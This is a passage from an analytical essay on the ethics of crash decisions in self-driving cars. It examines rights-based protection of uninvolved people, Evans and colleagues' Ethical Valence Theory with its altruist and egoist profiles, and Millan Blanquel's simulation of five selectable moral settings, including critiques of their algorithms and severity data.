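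They offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved. The rights version comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. On this version, a person is uninvolved if she would be unharmed as long as the car took no action. The claims version comes from Thomson. In one of her trolley cases, the five workers on the main track know about the danger and receive extra pay for it, while the person on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a promise of safety. Thomson thinks the picnicker has the stronger claim not to be killed by the mayor. Applied to traffic, this means a person is uninvolved if she can reasonably expect to be safe where she is and hasn't accepted the hazards of the road.

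Hübner and White don't choose between these versions, but they can give different answers.

| Person | Rights version | Claims version |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian who steps into the car's path | Involved | Involved |
| The car's passenger, if swerving means hitting a wall | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Occupant of a car in the next lane | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Pedestrian on the pavement | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |

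Read literally, the rights version forbids the car to swerve in the running example, because the passenger would be safe if the car stayed on course. That is a strange result, since the passenger is riding in the car that threatens the pedestrians. Foot herself thought that the driver of a runaway trolley should steer towards the smaller group, because he will kill someone either way. Hübner and White suggest that a programmer is more like a bystander at a switch than a driver, but this is hard to accept because the programmer's company built the car and put it on the road.

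The claims version is more convincing. It treats everyone in the running example as involved, so the car swerves to minimise harm. The claims version also protects the person on the pavement without giving priority to everyone outside the car. A pedestrian on a marked crossing is a harder case, since she is in the road but has good reason to expect to be safe there.

Hübner and White don't make the protection depend on how many people the car could save. Berkey tentatively agrees that it may be wrong to swerve into one pedestrian even to protect several occupants from very serious harm. Kauppinen also believes in rights against harm, but allows that averting a catastrophe might justify harming someone innocent. It seems that some number of deaths must outweigh one, but any exact limit would be arbitrary. In practice, banning the car from certain areas lets other road users predict what it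 will do.

### How much can passengers be expected to accept?

Crisp has a different argument for protecting people outside. People disagree about whether a driver may hit a child to save her own life, but few would say that she acts wrongly if she swerves and dies. A driver who wants to avoid doing wrong should therefore swerve. Crisp applies the same reasoning to designers of self-driving cars and concludes that, other things being equal, the cars should kill their users rather than innocent people in the way.

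One of his readers objects that people approve of the swerve because the driver chooses to sacrifice herself, and that few would approve of forcing her. This seems right, since many people would think it wrong for a designer to kill a passenger. The designer therefore can't escape moral uncertainty by choosing the altruist rule. His argument does work for a passenger who rides alone and sets the rule herself.

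Kauppinen's argument requires the passenger to have chosen a risky activity, but not to have agreed to any particular rule. She must have chosen voluntarily, the risk must have been foreseeable, and she must have had a reasonable alternative. An adult riding to the cinema usually meets all of these conditions. A child in the back seat meets none of them, and an adult who can't drive and needs to reach a hospital may have had no reasonable alternative.

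A car could take some of this into account, for example by giving adult passengers a weight of 0.9 and children a weight of 1. Sensors could probably detect whether a child was on board, although a few adults might put a doll in the child seat to get the higher weight. The software would rarely have information about why an adult was travelling, so it would treat some people as having accepted a risk they could hardly have avoided. This mistake would matter only in close cases if their weight were 0.9, but if it were zero, they could die whenever the car had to choose between them and people outside.

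Absolute priority for people outside also applies no matter how many passengers are at risk. In an example from Scientific American's *Driverless Cars Will Face Moral Dilemmas*, a child runs after a ball into the path of a car carrying a family of four beside a steep cliff. A strict altruist rule could send the whole family over the edge. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an engineering framework that similarly ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. If such a ranking is strict, a small reduction in risk for someone at the top outweighs any increase for people lower down. Liability can't justify a strict ranking, because it comes in degrees, and the parents take on very little of it by deciding to go for a drive.

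People could also exploit a car that always swerved. Crisp considers someone who deliberately steps in front of a car to make it crash. If the software could identify such people, he thinks there would be a much stronger case for saving the passenger. If it couldn't, perhaps every car should stay on course, and carers should keep children away from roads even more strictly. That would be a drastic way to deter a few attackers, who would already be risking their own lives because the car might not swerve in time.

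Someone who wanted to make a car swerve could do it more safely with an object than by stepping into the road. One of Crisp's readers imagines people throwing large boxes in front of cars for sport, and a shop dummy would be more easily mistaken for a person. Under absolute altruism, a 1 per cent chance that the dummy was a person would be enough to send the car into the wall. With a passenger weight of 0.9 and the survival chances from the running example, the chance would have to be about 94 per cent.

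## Can a rule limit both selfishness and self-sacrifice?

An absolute egoist rule lets a pedestrian die to spare the passenger a tiny risk, and an absolute altruist rule does the reverse. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe rules that favour one side only until the other faces severe injury. The rules are part of their Ethical Valence Theory, which they offer as a tool for engineers, not an account of what morality requires. Evans's doctoral thesis, *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems* (2021), presents the theory as a middle way between programming a car with a strict moral theory and having it learn from large collections of people's moral preferences.

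### Claims, valences and profiles

Everyone in or near the car has a claim to safety, which is a moral reason for the car to avoid hurting them. The worse the injury a person would suffer, the stronger their claim. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it for the car to protect someone like them. A child and an adult who face the same injury may have equal claims but different valences. A moral profile is the procedure that combines claims and valences to choose a manoeuvre.

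Evans and colleagues give a sample ranking, based on studies suggesting that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. From highest to lowest priority, it lists child pedestrians, pedestrians aged 65 or over, children in vehicles, people aged 65 or over in vehicles, other adult pedestrians, and other adults in vehicles. A group with more high-ranking members takes priority over a group with fewer.

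They define two profiles:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's passengers is not severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the car's passengers, as long as the risk to road users with a higher valence than the car is not severe.

The altruist profile assumes that a passenger may be willing to accept some injury for a stranger's sake, but not death or a serious disability. Evans and colleagues hope this profile will calm fears of "killer cars". They think the egoist profile could make cars more acceptable to society if the ranking favoured small children, the elderly and disabled people.

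Neither profile is utilitarian. Evans and colleagues think a passenger can reasonably expect some loyalty from her own car, and they take from Scanlon the idea that claims belong to individuals and aren't added together. They depart from him on who does the reasoning. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The car's designers must answer that question in advance, and the car only applies their answer.

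### From speed to severity

The theory measures harm by how abruptly a collision changes a person's velocity. For road user *k*,

$$h_k=c_k\,\lVert v_f-v_k\rVert,\qquad c_k=\frac{1}{1-P_k}$$

where *v*ₖ is the velocity just before impact, *v*_f is the velocity just after it, and *P*ₖ is the probability of a severe injury. The constant *c*ₖ stands for physical vulnerability. When two vehicles collide, the software assumes that they move on together and conserve momentum, so the lighter one changes velocity more. A pedestrian takes on the car's velocity while the car's own stays the same, so hitting a pedestrian causes the passengers no harm. A wall stops the car dead.

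A severe injury is level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale that runs to 6. Evans and colleagues generally call a risk severe when the chance of such an injury reaches 10 per cent, and they convert this threshold into limits on the speed difference between the two parties. The limit is about 25 km/h for a pedestrian. For people in vehicles, it is 28 km/h when hit from the front, 38 km/h from behind, 20 km/h on the driver's side and 23 km/h on the passenger's side.

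Ordinary driving software controls the car until every available manoeuvre would endanger its passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. If avoiding injury conflicts with the traffic rules, avoiding injury comes first. When every manoeuvre leads to a collision, a car with the altruist profile takes these steps:

1. For each manoeuvre, calculate the harm to every road user in each collision that might result.
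2. Use these figures to calculate each road user's expected harm. A manoeuvre usually has a 0.8 chance of going as planned and a 0.1 chance of turning into each neighbouring manoeuvre.
3. Keep only the manoeuvres that don't put the passengers at severe risk.
4. From these, choose the one with the least expected harm to the highest-ranking road user. If there is a tie, choose the one that is best for the passengers.
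5. If step 3 leaves nothing, choose the manoeuvre with the least expected harm to the passengers.

Threshold egoism swaps the roles of passengers and higher-ranking road users. The car rules out manoeuvres that put those road users at severe risk, then chooses the remaining one that is safest for its passengers.

### One dilemma at two speeds

Evans and colleagues apply both profiles to a self-driving BMW X5 carrying a child and two adults. It can swerve left into an oncoming Citroën C-Zero, continue straight into a child on foot, or swerve right into a wall. The Citroën carries a child and a person aged 65 or over. The child on foot therefore ranks first, the Citroën second and the BMW last. Both cars travel at 54 km/h in one version and 27 km/h in the other.

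| BMW's speed and manoeuvre | Speed difference at impact | Expected harm, BMW | Expected harm, child on foot | Expected harm, Citroën |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h, hit the Citroën | 83 km/h | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 |
| 54 km/h, hit the child | 51 km/h | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 |
| 54 km/h, hit the wall | 51 km/h | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 27 km/h, hit the Citroën | 54 km/h | 4.08 | 0.56 | 9.76 |
| 27 km/h, hit the child | 20 km/h | 1.12 | 4.51 | 1.08 |
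| 27 km/h, hit the wall | 22 km/h | 4.86 | 0.56 | 0 |

At 27 km/h, hitting the wall and hitting the child are both within the limits, so the altruist car hits the wall and the egoist car hits the child. At 54 km/h, all three collisions exceed the limits and the cars swap choices. The altruist car runs over the child because that is safest for its passengers, while the egoist car drives its own passengers into the wall.

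The reversal happens because each profile changes sides once it reaches its limit. If the only options are a wall and a pedestrian who outranks the passengers, there are four possibilities:

| | Pedestrian would not be at severe risk | Pedestrian would be at severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Passengers would not be at severe risk from the wall** | Altruist hits the wall, egoist hits the pedestrian | Both hit the wall |
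| **Passengers would be at severe risk from the wall** | Both hit the pedestrian | Altruist hits the pedestrian, egoist hits the wall |

When only one side faces severe injury, both profiles protect that side. This improves on the absolute rules and is hard to object to. But when both sides face severe injury, no rule can satisfy both limits, and each profile no longer follows the priority it is named after.

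The running example is one of these cases. Assuming all five people are adults under 65, the pedestrians outrank the passenger. Both collisions would probably be fatal, so the altruist car brakes and hits the four pedestrians, while the egoist car swerves into the wall. The altruist car would do the same if there were forty pedestrians. A buyer who chose "altruism" to spare other people would get the opposite result in the most serious crashes.

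The altruist profile's limit also fits a rescuer better than a passenger, who is riding in the vehicle that creates the danger.

### Is the limit arbitrary?

Any sharp limit treats nearly identical cases differently. Suppose an altruist car can either hit a wall at 27 km/h or hit a child at 60 km/h. It hits the wall. If it would hit the wall at 29 km/h, it hits the child instead, because the passengers' chance of severe injury has risen slightly above one in ten. The step that rules out the wall does not depend on how badly the child would be hurt. With the continuous weight on Contissa and colleagues' dial, such a small change in the passengers' risk would change the choice only if the two options were already almost equal.

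Evans and colleagues reply that their profiles are only illustrations. They concede that switching from one side's harm to the other's may look extreme, and say that engineers could devise any number of compromises, such as reducing both harms at once. This answers the complaint about these two profiles, but it doesn't settle which compromise to choose or why the limit should be 10 per cent.

The data behind the limits also match the ranking poorly. The figures for people in vehicles come from American crashes involving belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, so they don't cover children or people over 65, the groups that the sample ranking singles out.

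A more practical problem is that the published algorithm and the worked example test severity differently. In the example, Evans and colleagues compare the limits with the speed difference between the two parties, while the algorithm uses the change in the car's own speed. In the slower collision with the Citroën, the heavy BMW's speed changes by only about 18 km/h, so the algorithm would allow that manoeuvre. Hitting the Citroën is as good for the child on foot as hitting the wall, and the tie-break selects the Citroën because that is better for the BMW's passengers. The altruist car would therefore crash into a vehicle carrying another child. The procedure doesn't prevent this because it accounts for only the highest-ranking road user and the car's own passengers.

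### Automated driving without moral agents

In 2023, four of the five researchers revised the theory in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. They argue that a self-driving car is not a moral agent, because computers process symbols without understanding what they refer to, as when a program labels a picture "cat" without understanding what a cat is. In their view, moral deliberation draws on a lifetime of education and reflection about ideas such as dignity, which nobody can reduce to numbers. They also worry that people who see machines as moral agents will hold the machines responsible for their actions and may want to give them legal personhood.

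A machine without morals can still treat people wrongly. The researchers imagine a coffee machine that needs no coins and decides whom to serve. If it serves young men but never old women, the result is discriminatory, even though the machine has no concept of age or sex. Its makers ought to prevent that. The researchers use the term "tactical ethics" for limits on what a machine may do when people's claims conflict, and "structural ethics" for matters such as privacy and transparency in how companies design and sell the machine.

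The conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether software can understand anything. People chose the ranking and the limits before the car reached the road, and they can be asked to defend those choices.

The 2023 revision also offers a new rule based on Rawls, which minimises the largest expected harm, provided that everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. An earlier version, in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020), starts from the manoeuvre that spreads expected harm most evenly, then tries to reduce the largest harm without increasing anyone else's.

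Suppose braking gives the passenger an expected harm of 8 and a pedestrian 7, while swerving gives them 3 and 7.5. The earlier rule starts from braking, the more equal option, and doesn't allow a switch to swerving because the pedestrian would be slightly worse off. With a danger threshold of 4, the 2023 rule rejects braking because braking leaves both people above the threshold, and chooses swerving, which lowers both the largest harm and the total.

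In the running example, the threshold reverses Leben's result. If the car brakes, all four pedestrians, not just the worst off, are far above any sensible threshold. If it swerves, only the passenger is above it, so the car swerves. This works only if the software counts the pedestrians separately. De Moura and colleagues represent each road user by a single harm figure and ignore how many people are in a vehicle or a group. A planner that did the same would treat the four pedestrians as one and brake.

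When no manoeuvre can bring the harms below the threshold, the valences determine who has the strongest claim to a lower risk. The threshold doesn't exist yet. The researchers suggest basing it on the probability of severe injury, but say most of the detailed crash data they would need are in private databases.

The rule has two further restrictions. The car must not endanger people who did not help create the dilemma, so it may never drive on the pavement. It must also follow the traffic code, which reverses the 2020 position that avoiding injury comes first. The researchers argue that the code already settles conflicting claims in normal traffic, and that anyone harmed by a car that broke it could fairly object, perhaps in court.

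That is a good reason not to swerve into an oncoming driver who is obeying the law. It is a much weaker reason if nobody is on the other side of the line. Suppose the car must either hit a child or cross a solid white line and hit an empty parked van. A strict reading of the restriction would make it hit the child. An exception for manoeuvres that endanger nobody else would solve this without affecting the argument about fairness.

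### Valences as weights

In 2020 a valence was a place in a ranking, but in 2023 it became a number that multiplies a person's expected harm. In the utilitarian version of the theory, the car takes the manoeuvre *a* with the smallest weighted total:

$$\min_a\sum_i w_i\,h_i(a)$$

A weighted sum of harms is like the dial with a separate setting for each person. It also needs a better measure of harm, because the car now compares one person's harm with another's. In the 2020 example, the vulnerability constant works out at about 1.11 both for the child struck at 51 km/h and for the BMW's passengers hitting the wall at 51 km/h. Their harm scores are almost identical, 15.71 and 15.80, although the passengers have seat belts and a steel frame around them. This flaw doesn't undermine the two profiles, because they minimise one side's harm at a time, but it does undermine a weighted sum.

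An egalitarian version of the rule multiplies each expected harm by its variance to discourage very unequal outcomes. If the variance measures differences between people, a manoeuvre that is certain to kill everyone scores zero, which is better than the score of any unequal alternative.

The 2023 paper also extends valences to ordinary driving, where the 2020 theory didn't use them. A higher weight makes the car slow down or keep further away from someone with a stronger claim. Passengers may lose little by this. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* reports that a planner trained to lower everyone's risk also put its own car at less risk than a selfish version that considered only the car's own safety, and attributes this to how road users react to one another. But extra room for one person can mean less for another, and a ranking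 that would almost never matter if it applied only to crashes could affect millions of ordinary journeys.

### Who decides who ranks higher?

The limit on selfishness protects only people who rank higher than the car's own passengers. In the 54 km/h example, the egoist BMW spares the people in the Citroën only because one of them is at least 65. If that person were 40, the Citroën would no longer outrank the BMW, and the BMW would hit it to reduce its own passengers' expected harm from 12.64 to 7.02. An egoist car with a child on board could also run over an adult pedestrian at any speed, because the pedestrian would not outrank the child.

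Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "quite clearly discriminates" between road users. They note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects distinctions based on personal features, and suggest that ranking people by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, might satisfy the commission. They also argue that the car never chooses by valence alone, because it also considers how badly each person would be hurt. That is true of the theory in general, but in the altruist profile the car does choose which outsider to protect by valence alone.

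Leaving age out would remove the most objectionable part of the ranking, but the Citroën would still not outrank the BMW, so the egoist car would hit the Citroën. A better fix would be to apply the limit to everyone outside the car, whatever their rank. Threshold egoism would then put passengers first unless somebody else faced severe injury, a principle that is simpler and easier to defend.

Evans and colleagues want surveys to inform the valences and expect the results to vary between cultures, since some favour the old and others the young. They warn that age could be counted twice, because older people are more easily injured and so already have stronger claims. The 2023 paper adds that a valence should reflect vulnerability, fairness or liability, not a person's popularity.

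That is difficult to get from a survey. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a study in which 79.7 per cent of participants preferred to save people of high social status when they had to choose a side. When they could choose to treat both sides equally, the figure fell to 12.7 per cent. Valences based on the first answer would give the car a preference that most participants didn't hold. Even a well-designed survey shows only what people think, and they may be wrong. Public attitudes can't make an unfair ranking fair, but they could reasonably help to choose between rankings that are already defensible on other grounds.

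Hölzer also doubts that cars could apply a detailed ranking. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2020 that object-classification software could detect features such as age and gender. According to Hölzer, current systems can't do this reliably, and can't always tell how many people are present. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, so a ranking that puts children first would be least dependable for them.

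Some newer work avoids ranking people by personal features. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) considers a car overtaking a vulnerable road user on a two-way road. The framework scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on how well it meets the priorities of drivers, vulnerable road users and policymakers. This keeps competing claims but ties them to people's roles. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) criticise frameworks that rely on a single ethical theory and call for clearly defined moral attributes to guide the car. The first criticism largely doesn't apply to the Ethical Valence Theory, which can accommodate several ethical theories, but its valences are moral attributes that need a clearer definition.

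In *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, slides for a talk in July 2025, Evans (2025) tells her audience to stop talking about the trolley problem and calls the reliance on public acceptability "old school". She now gives more attention to rights, trust, bias and privacy, including how much a car should be allowed to know about the people around it. A car that ranked people by age would have to collect the age of everyone it passed.

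## What happens when five theories drive the same simulated car?

Evans and colleagues compared two profiles on a single dilemma. Engineers at the University of Sheffield gave one simulated car five settings, each meant to follow a different moral theory. The owner chooses utilitarian, distributive justice, Kantian, altruist or egoist behaviour on the dashboard screen, and the car uses that setting only when it can't avoid a collision.

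Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed the system and ranked what each theory should protect. Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, turned the rankings into code and ran them through four simulated emergencies. The researchers argue for a menu of settings because people disagree about ethics, both within and between countries, and are unlikely to accept an expert committee's verdict. But a menu is useful only if its settings make the car behave differently, and the five theories produced only two patterns of behaviour in the simulations.

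### Eight concerns, five rankings

The system starts from eight concerns, which each theory ranks by importance. Four of them largely determine what the car does: harm as few people as possible, do as little damage as possible to any one person, don't harm passengers, and don't harm people outside. "People outside" means pedestrians and bystanders, but not anyone in another vehicle.

| Rank | Utilitarian | Distributive justice | Kantian | Altruist | Egoist |
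|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewest people harmed | Least damage to any one person | People outside | People outside | Passengers |
| 2 | Least damage to any one person | Fewest people harmed | Fewest people harmed | Passengers | People outside |
| 3 | Passengers (tied) | Passengers (tied) | Passengers | Fewest people harmed | Fewest people harmed |
| 4 | People outside (tied) | People outside (tied) | Least damage to any one person | Least damage to any one person | Least damage to any one person |

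The other four concerns come in the same order under every theory: vehicles with people in them, children or incapacitated people inside the car, animals, and inanimate objects such as walls, poles and empty cars.

The utilitarian and distributive justice rankings differ only in their first two places. In Millan Blanquel's example, if the priority is the least damage to any one person, it is better to hurt two people who both survive than to sacrifice one so that the other is unharmed. The Kantian ranking puts people outside the car first to avoid using them as a means, although a car that runs over pedestrians isn't using them.

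The 2020 paper also had a sixth ranking, called deontological, which put children and incapacitated passengers level with people outside the car and adult passengers fifth, because a healthy adult can accept the risk of travelling and a child can't. This is close to the distinction Kauppinen's argument requires, but the thesis leaves this ranking out. Children in the car now rank sixth under every theory, and none of the published algorithms takes them into account.

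### Scoring a crash

The decision-making program is a belief-desire-intention agent, a common software design that keeps a list of facts, a list of goals and a current plan. The facts include the number of people in the car, the number outside it and the nearest object on each side. The program brakes if there is enough time. Otherwise, it can steer left, steer right or stay on course.

To compare directions, it calculates a severity score:

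$$\gamma=\alpha+\beta$$

Here *α* is the crash severity, a number between 0 and 1 that Millan Blanquel took from American accident statistics. It is 0.17 for hitting a pedestrian, for example, and 0.012 for a parked vehicle. The other term, *β*, is a priority value for whatever the car would hit: 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects. A higher score is worse.

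Hitting a pedestrian therefore scores 0.57. The worst collision with another vehicle, an angle collision, scores 0.47, and no animal or object scores more than 0.25. These values are the same whichever theory the owner chooses, so the score is weighted towards protecting pedestrians even under the egoist setting. The score includes no separate measure of danger to passengers.

### Three of the algorithms

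Every setting takes a free lane if there is one, checking the left side first. If both sides are blocked, the distributive justice setting takes these steps:

1. Calculate the severity score for each direction.
2. Count the passengers and people outside who would be involved in each.
3. Multiply the count by the score, and take the direction with the smallest result.

The altruist setting works differently:

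1. If the car can avoid pedestrians on one side only, steer to that side.
2. If there are pedestrians on both sides, steer to the side with fewer of them, or left if the numbers are equal.
3. If the car can avoid pedestrians on both sides, steer to the side with the lower severity score.

The second step has an obvious gap because the algorithm doesn't consider staying on course. With one pedestrian ahead and two on each side, the altruist car steers left and hits two people. Elsewhere in the thesis, Millan Blanquel gives almost exactly this case as a reason for the car to go straight.

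The egoist setting has a limit built in:

1. Calculate the severity score for each direction.
2. If there are at least as many passengers as people outside, take the direction with the lowest score.
3. If people outside outnumber the passengers, rule out any direction that would hit them, and take the lowest score among the rest.

Millan Blanquel treats the third step as a legal requirement, because the law would not let a car trade two or more lives for one. This rule limits only how many people the car may sacrifice, unlike a cap on how much weight Contissa and colleagues' dial can give the passenger. It stops the car from running over two pedestrians to protect a passenger travelling alone, but it doesn't stop the car from running over one to save that passenger from a bruise.

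### Four emergencies

In the simulations, the car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, on a four-lane road. The thesis describes three scenarios and runs the third with two different sets of people:

- **Scenario I:** A pedestrian crosses from the right. There is a parked car to the right, and the lanes to the left are empty. The car has two passengers.
- **Scenario II:** One pedestrian crosses while another stands in the right-hand lane. A lorry is approaching on the left. The car has two passengers, according to the text.
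- **Scenario IIIA:** Two pedestrians step out from between cars on the right, and a lorry is approaching on the left. The car has one passenger.
- **Scenario IIIB:** The road is the same as in IIIA, but there is one pedestrian and the car has two passengers.

| Scenario | Utilitarian | Distributive justice | Kantian | Altruist | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Left, hits nobody | Left, hits nobody | Left, hits nobody | Left, hits nobody | Left, hits nobody |
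| II | Stays on course, hits a pedestrian | Left, hits the lorry | Left, hits the lorry | Left, hits the lorry | Stays on course, hits a pedestrian |
| IIIA | Right, hits a parked car | Right, hits a parked car | Right, hits a parked car | Right, hits a parked car | Right, hits a parked car |
| IIIB | Stays on course, hits a pedestrian | Right, hits a parked car | Right, hits a parked car | Right, hits a parked car | Stays on course, hits a pedestrian |

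The utilitarian and egoist cars made the same choice as each other in every scenario, and the other three cars also always agreed with one another. In Scenarios I and IIIA, all five cars made the same choice.

Millan Blanquel attributes the matching outcomes to the small number of manoeuvres available, and argues that the reasoning behind a decision matters more than the manoeuvre. People want to know why a car did what it did, and the program's logs would help investigators. But an owner choosing a setting is choosing how the car will behave, so if the egoist and utilitarian settings do the same thing, offering both gives her very little extra choice.

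### Why there were only two patterns

More manoeuvres to choose from would not have made the algorithms disagree much more, because most of their agreement is built into the code. The Kantian algorithm differs from the altruist one only in how it chooses when the car can't avoid pedestrians on either side, and none of the scenarios tests this.

The distributive justice setting matches them because of how it counts people. In the logs, everyone in the car counts as involved in every collision, including one with a pedestrian. A car with five passengers therefore involves five people if it hits a vehicle and six if it hits a pedestrian. Hitting a pedestrian also has the highest severity score, so it scores 6 × 0.57 = 3.42, compared with 5 × 0.47 = 2.35 for an angle collision, the most severe kind with a vehicle. On the published values, this setting will always avoid pedestrians if it can,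 however many passengers it endangers, which makes it altruist in practice.

The utilitarian and egoist settings agree because both depend on whether the passengers outnumber the people outside. An unrestricted egoist car would differ from a utilitarian one mainly when one passenger faced several pedestrians, and the legal limit rules out those cases. The remaining difference is in a tie between one passenger and one pedestrian, where the egoist algorithm produces a decision but the utilitarian one, which compares the numbers strictly, does not. Millan Blanquel suggests using the egoist setting to break such ties, but none of the scenarios has one passenger and one person outside.

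The published algorithms don't fully account for the results either. In scenario IIIB, the egoist car's logged score for hitting the parked car is 0.012. Hitting the pedestrian should score at least 0.4, so the second step of the algorithm would steer the car right, but in the simulation it stayed on course because avoiding the pedestrian would have harmed the passengers. In scenario II, only the left side has no pedestrian. The published utilitarian algorithm steers left in such a case if passengers are in the majority, but the simulated car went straight on. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the thesis might therefore get different behaviour.

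The choice in scenario IIIB is also hard to defend on utilitarian grounds. The car hits a pedestrian at around 50 km/h so that two passengers don't hit a parked car. That minimises the number of people harmed only if a passenger in a collision counts as harmed to the same degree as a pedestrian who is hit. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, records 7,314 pedestrians killed and 68,244 injured, so about 10 per cent of the casualties died. Among people in vehicles, 25,746 were killed and 2,223,735 injured, so about 1 per cent died. These are averages over every kind of crash, but two passengers at 1 per cent each are still a much smaller expected loss than one pedestrian at 10 per cent, so a car that minimised expected harm would hit the parked car.

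### Justice turned into a total

Distributive justice changed more than any other theory when it was programmed. Millan Blanquel starts from Rawls's original position, and the ranking keeps some of its concern for the worst-off by giving first priority to minimising the damage to any one person. The algorithm, however, multiplies the number of people by a severity score for the whole manoeuvre, which produces a kind of total that can't show who is worst off.

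The logs follow yet another formula, which adds the number of people to the severity score. Scenario II can be worked both ways:

| | Left, into the lorry | Right, towards the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 2 | 3 |
| Severity score | 0.372 | 0.35 |
| People × severity (published algorithm) | 0.744 | 1.05 |
| People + severity (log) | 2.372 | 3.35 |

Staying on course also involves three people. The log gives no score for this option, but using the published value of 0.57, the score would be 1.71 by multiplication and 3.57 by addition. Both formulas select the lorry.

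They can disagree in other cases. Every severity score is below 1, so when the program adds, one extra person outweighs any difference in severity. The car takes the direction that involves the fewest people and uses severity only to break ties. This is the utilitarian ranking, so the logged version of distributive justice reverses the two theories' priorities.

Neither formula gives the right answer in Millan Blanquel's own example, in which the car should injure two people who survive rather than kill one. Suppose death has a severity of 1 and a serious injury 0.6. Multiplying severity by the number of people gives 1.0 for one death and 1.2 for two injuries, while adding them gives 2.0 and 2.6. The death scores lower both times, so a car using either formula would kill the one person.

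If the severity score represented the damage to the worst-off person, the ranking would send the car to the right in scenario II, because 0.35 is lower than 0.372. But the 0.35 is suspect, because turning right would hit a pedestrian, and the priority value for pedestrians is already 0.4 before the program adds anything for the crash. With the published score of 0.57, the ranking would select the lorry instead.

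Another correction, counting the lorry driver, would change the decision again. For the left turn, the program counts only the car's two passengers. Including the driver would make it three people in each direction. On the logged scores, the car would then turn right towards the bystander, whether it multiplied (1.05 against 1.116) or added (3.35 against 3.372). The omission also affects the altruist setting, where the car drives head-on into a lorry to protect people outside the car, although the lorry driver is also outside it and did nothing to cause the danger.

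Leben's rule would need each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, but the Sheffield program has only headcounts and types of object. In the case of the four pedestrians, braking involves five people at 0.57 each, for a score of 2.85, while swerving involves one person and a wall, for a score of at most 0.20. The distributive justice car swerves, whereas Leben's car brakes. The other four cars also swerve, including the egoist car, because the pedestrians outnumber its passenger.

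### Numbers from the wrong statistic

Millan Blanquel wanted the crash severity values to represent how dangerous each type of crash is, but based them on how many fatalities each type had produced. These counts came from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, one of the databases behind NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*. The system covers only crashes in which someone died, so the counts can show that a type of crash accounts for many deaths, but not how likely a crash of that type is to kill anyone.

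The difference is large. Angle collisions cause more deaths than any other type of collision between motor vehicles, about 8,400 in 2024 according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*, but they are also very common. Michigan Auto Law's *National Safety Council Stats for Head On Collisions* (2025), a law firm's copy of the council's estimates for 2022, gives the number of crashes of each type, so one can calculate deaths per crash.

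| Collision between vehicles | Severity value in the thesis | Fatal crashes | All crashes | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.17 | 7,200 | 2,930,000 | 3.0 |
| Rear-end | 0.072 | 2,800 | 3,680,000 | 0.9 |
| Sideswipe and other | 0.027 (sideswipe only) | 1,300 | 2,000,000 | 0.8 |
| Head-on | 0.010 | 4,300 | 400,000 | 14.5 |

A head-on collision is nearly five times as deadly as an angle collision, yet its printed severity is one-seventeenth as high. Counting deaths instead of calculating a death rate explains only part of this, since head-on collisions account for more fatal crashes than rear-end collisions and should score higher than them even on a count. The printed 0.010 is probably a typo for 0.10. Scaling the council's figures so that angle collisions score 0.17 gives head-on collisions a score of almost exactly 0.10.

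The simulation used neither number. The logged calculations give a head-on collision a severity of 0.072, which the printed table lists for rear-end collisions, and a rear-end collision 0.027, which the table lists for sideswipes. The difference matters in scenario IIIA. With the printed head-on severity of 0.010, hitting the lorry head-on would score 0.310 and hitting the parked car 0.312, so a car choosing by severity would steer into the lorry.

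The parked car's score also varies between runs of the same scenario. In IIIA, some settings classify the collision as rear-end and others as a collision with a parked vehicle, so the score for turning right is 0.277 for the utilitarian car and 0.012 for the altruist. This difference doesn't change the choice, because the lorry always scores higher. But it means the five theories were not tested with the same inputs, which weakens the comparison between them.

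The passenger count for scenario II is also inconsistent. The table of starting conditions lists one passenger, while the text and the logs list two. The simulation almost certainly ran with two, because the program counts only the car's occupants for the left turn, and it counted two people. With one passenger and two people outside, the limit on egoism would have applied, and both the egoist and utilitarian cars should have protected the pedestrians. All five theories would then have agreed in every scenario except IIIB.

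### What the thesis leaves open

Millan Blanquel acknowledges that the severity score is only one proposal and that a number may not be enough to justify an ethical decision. The statistics don't distinguish harm to pedestrians from harm to passengers, and the system assumes that hitting a pedestrian is always fatal, whatever the speed. When Millan Blanquel multiplied *α* by *β* instead of adding them, the utilitarian car's decisions stayed the same in every scenario. This only weakly supports the score, because the published utilitarian algorithm doesn't use it when passengers are in the majority.

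The simulation also assumes no uncertainty about where everyone is, what they are or what each manoeuvre will do. The car has one camera and one radar, both facing forward, and is the only vehicle on the road with an ethical setting. Nobody has tested whether owners would understand the screen, which would have to explain each theory and its consequences clearly. That would be difficult with the present settings, because the egoist option usually does the same thing as the utilitarian one.

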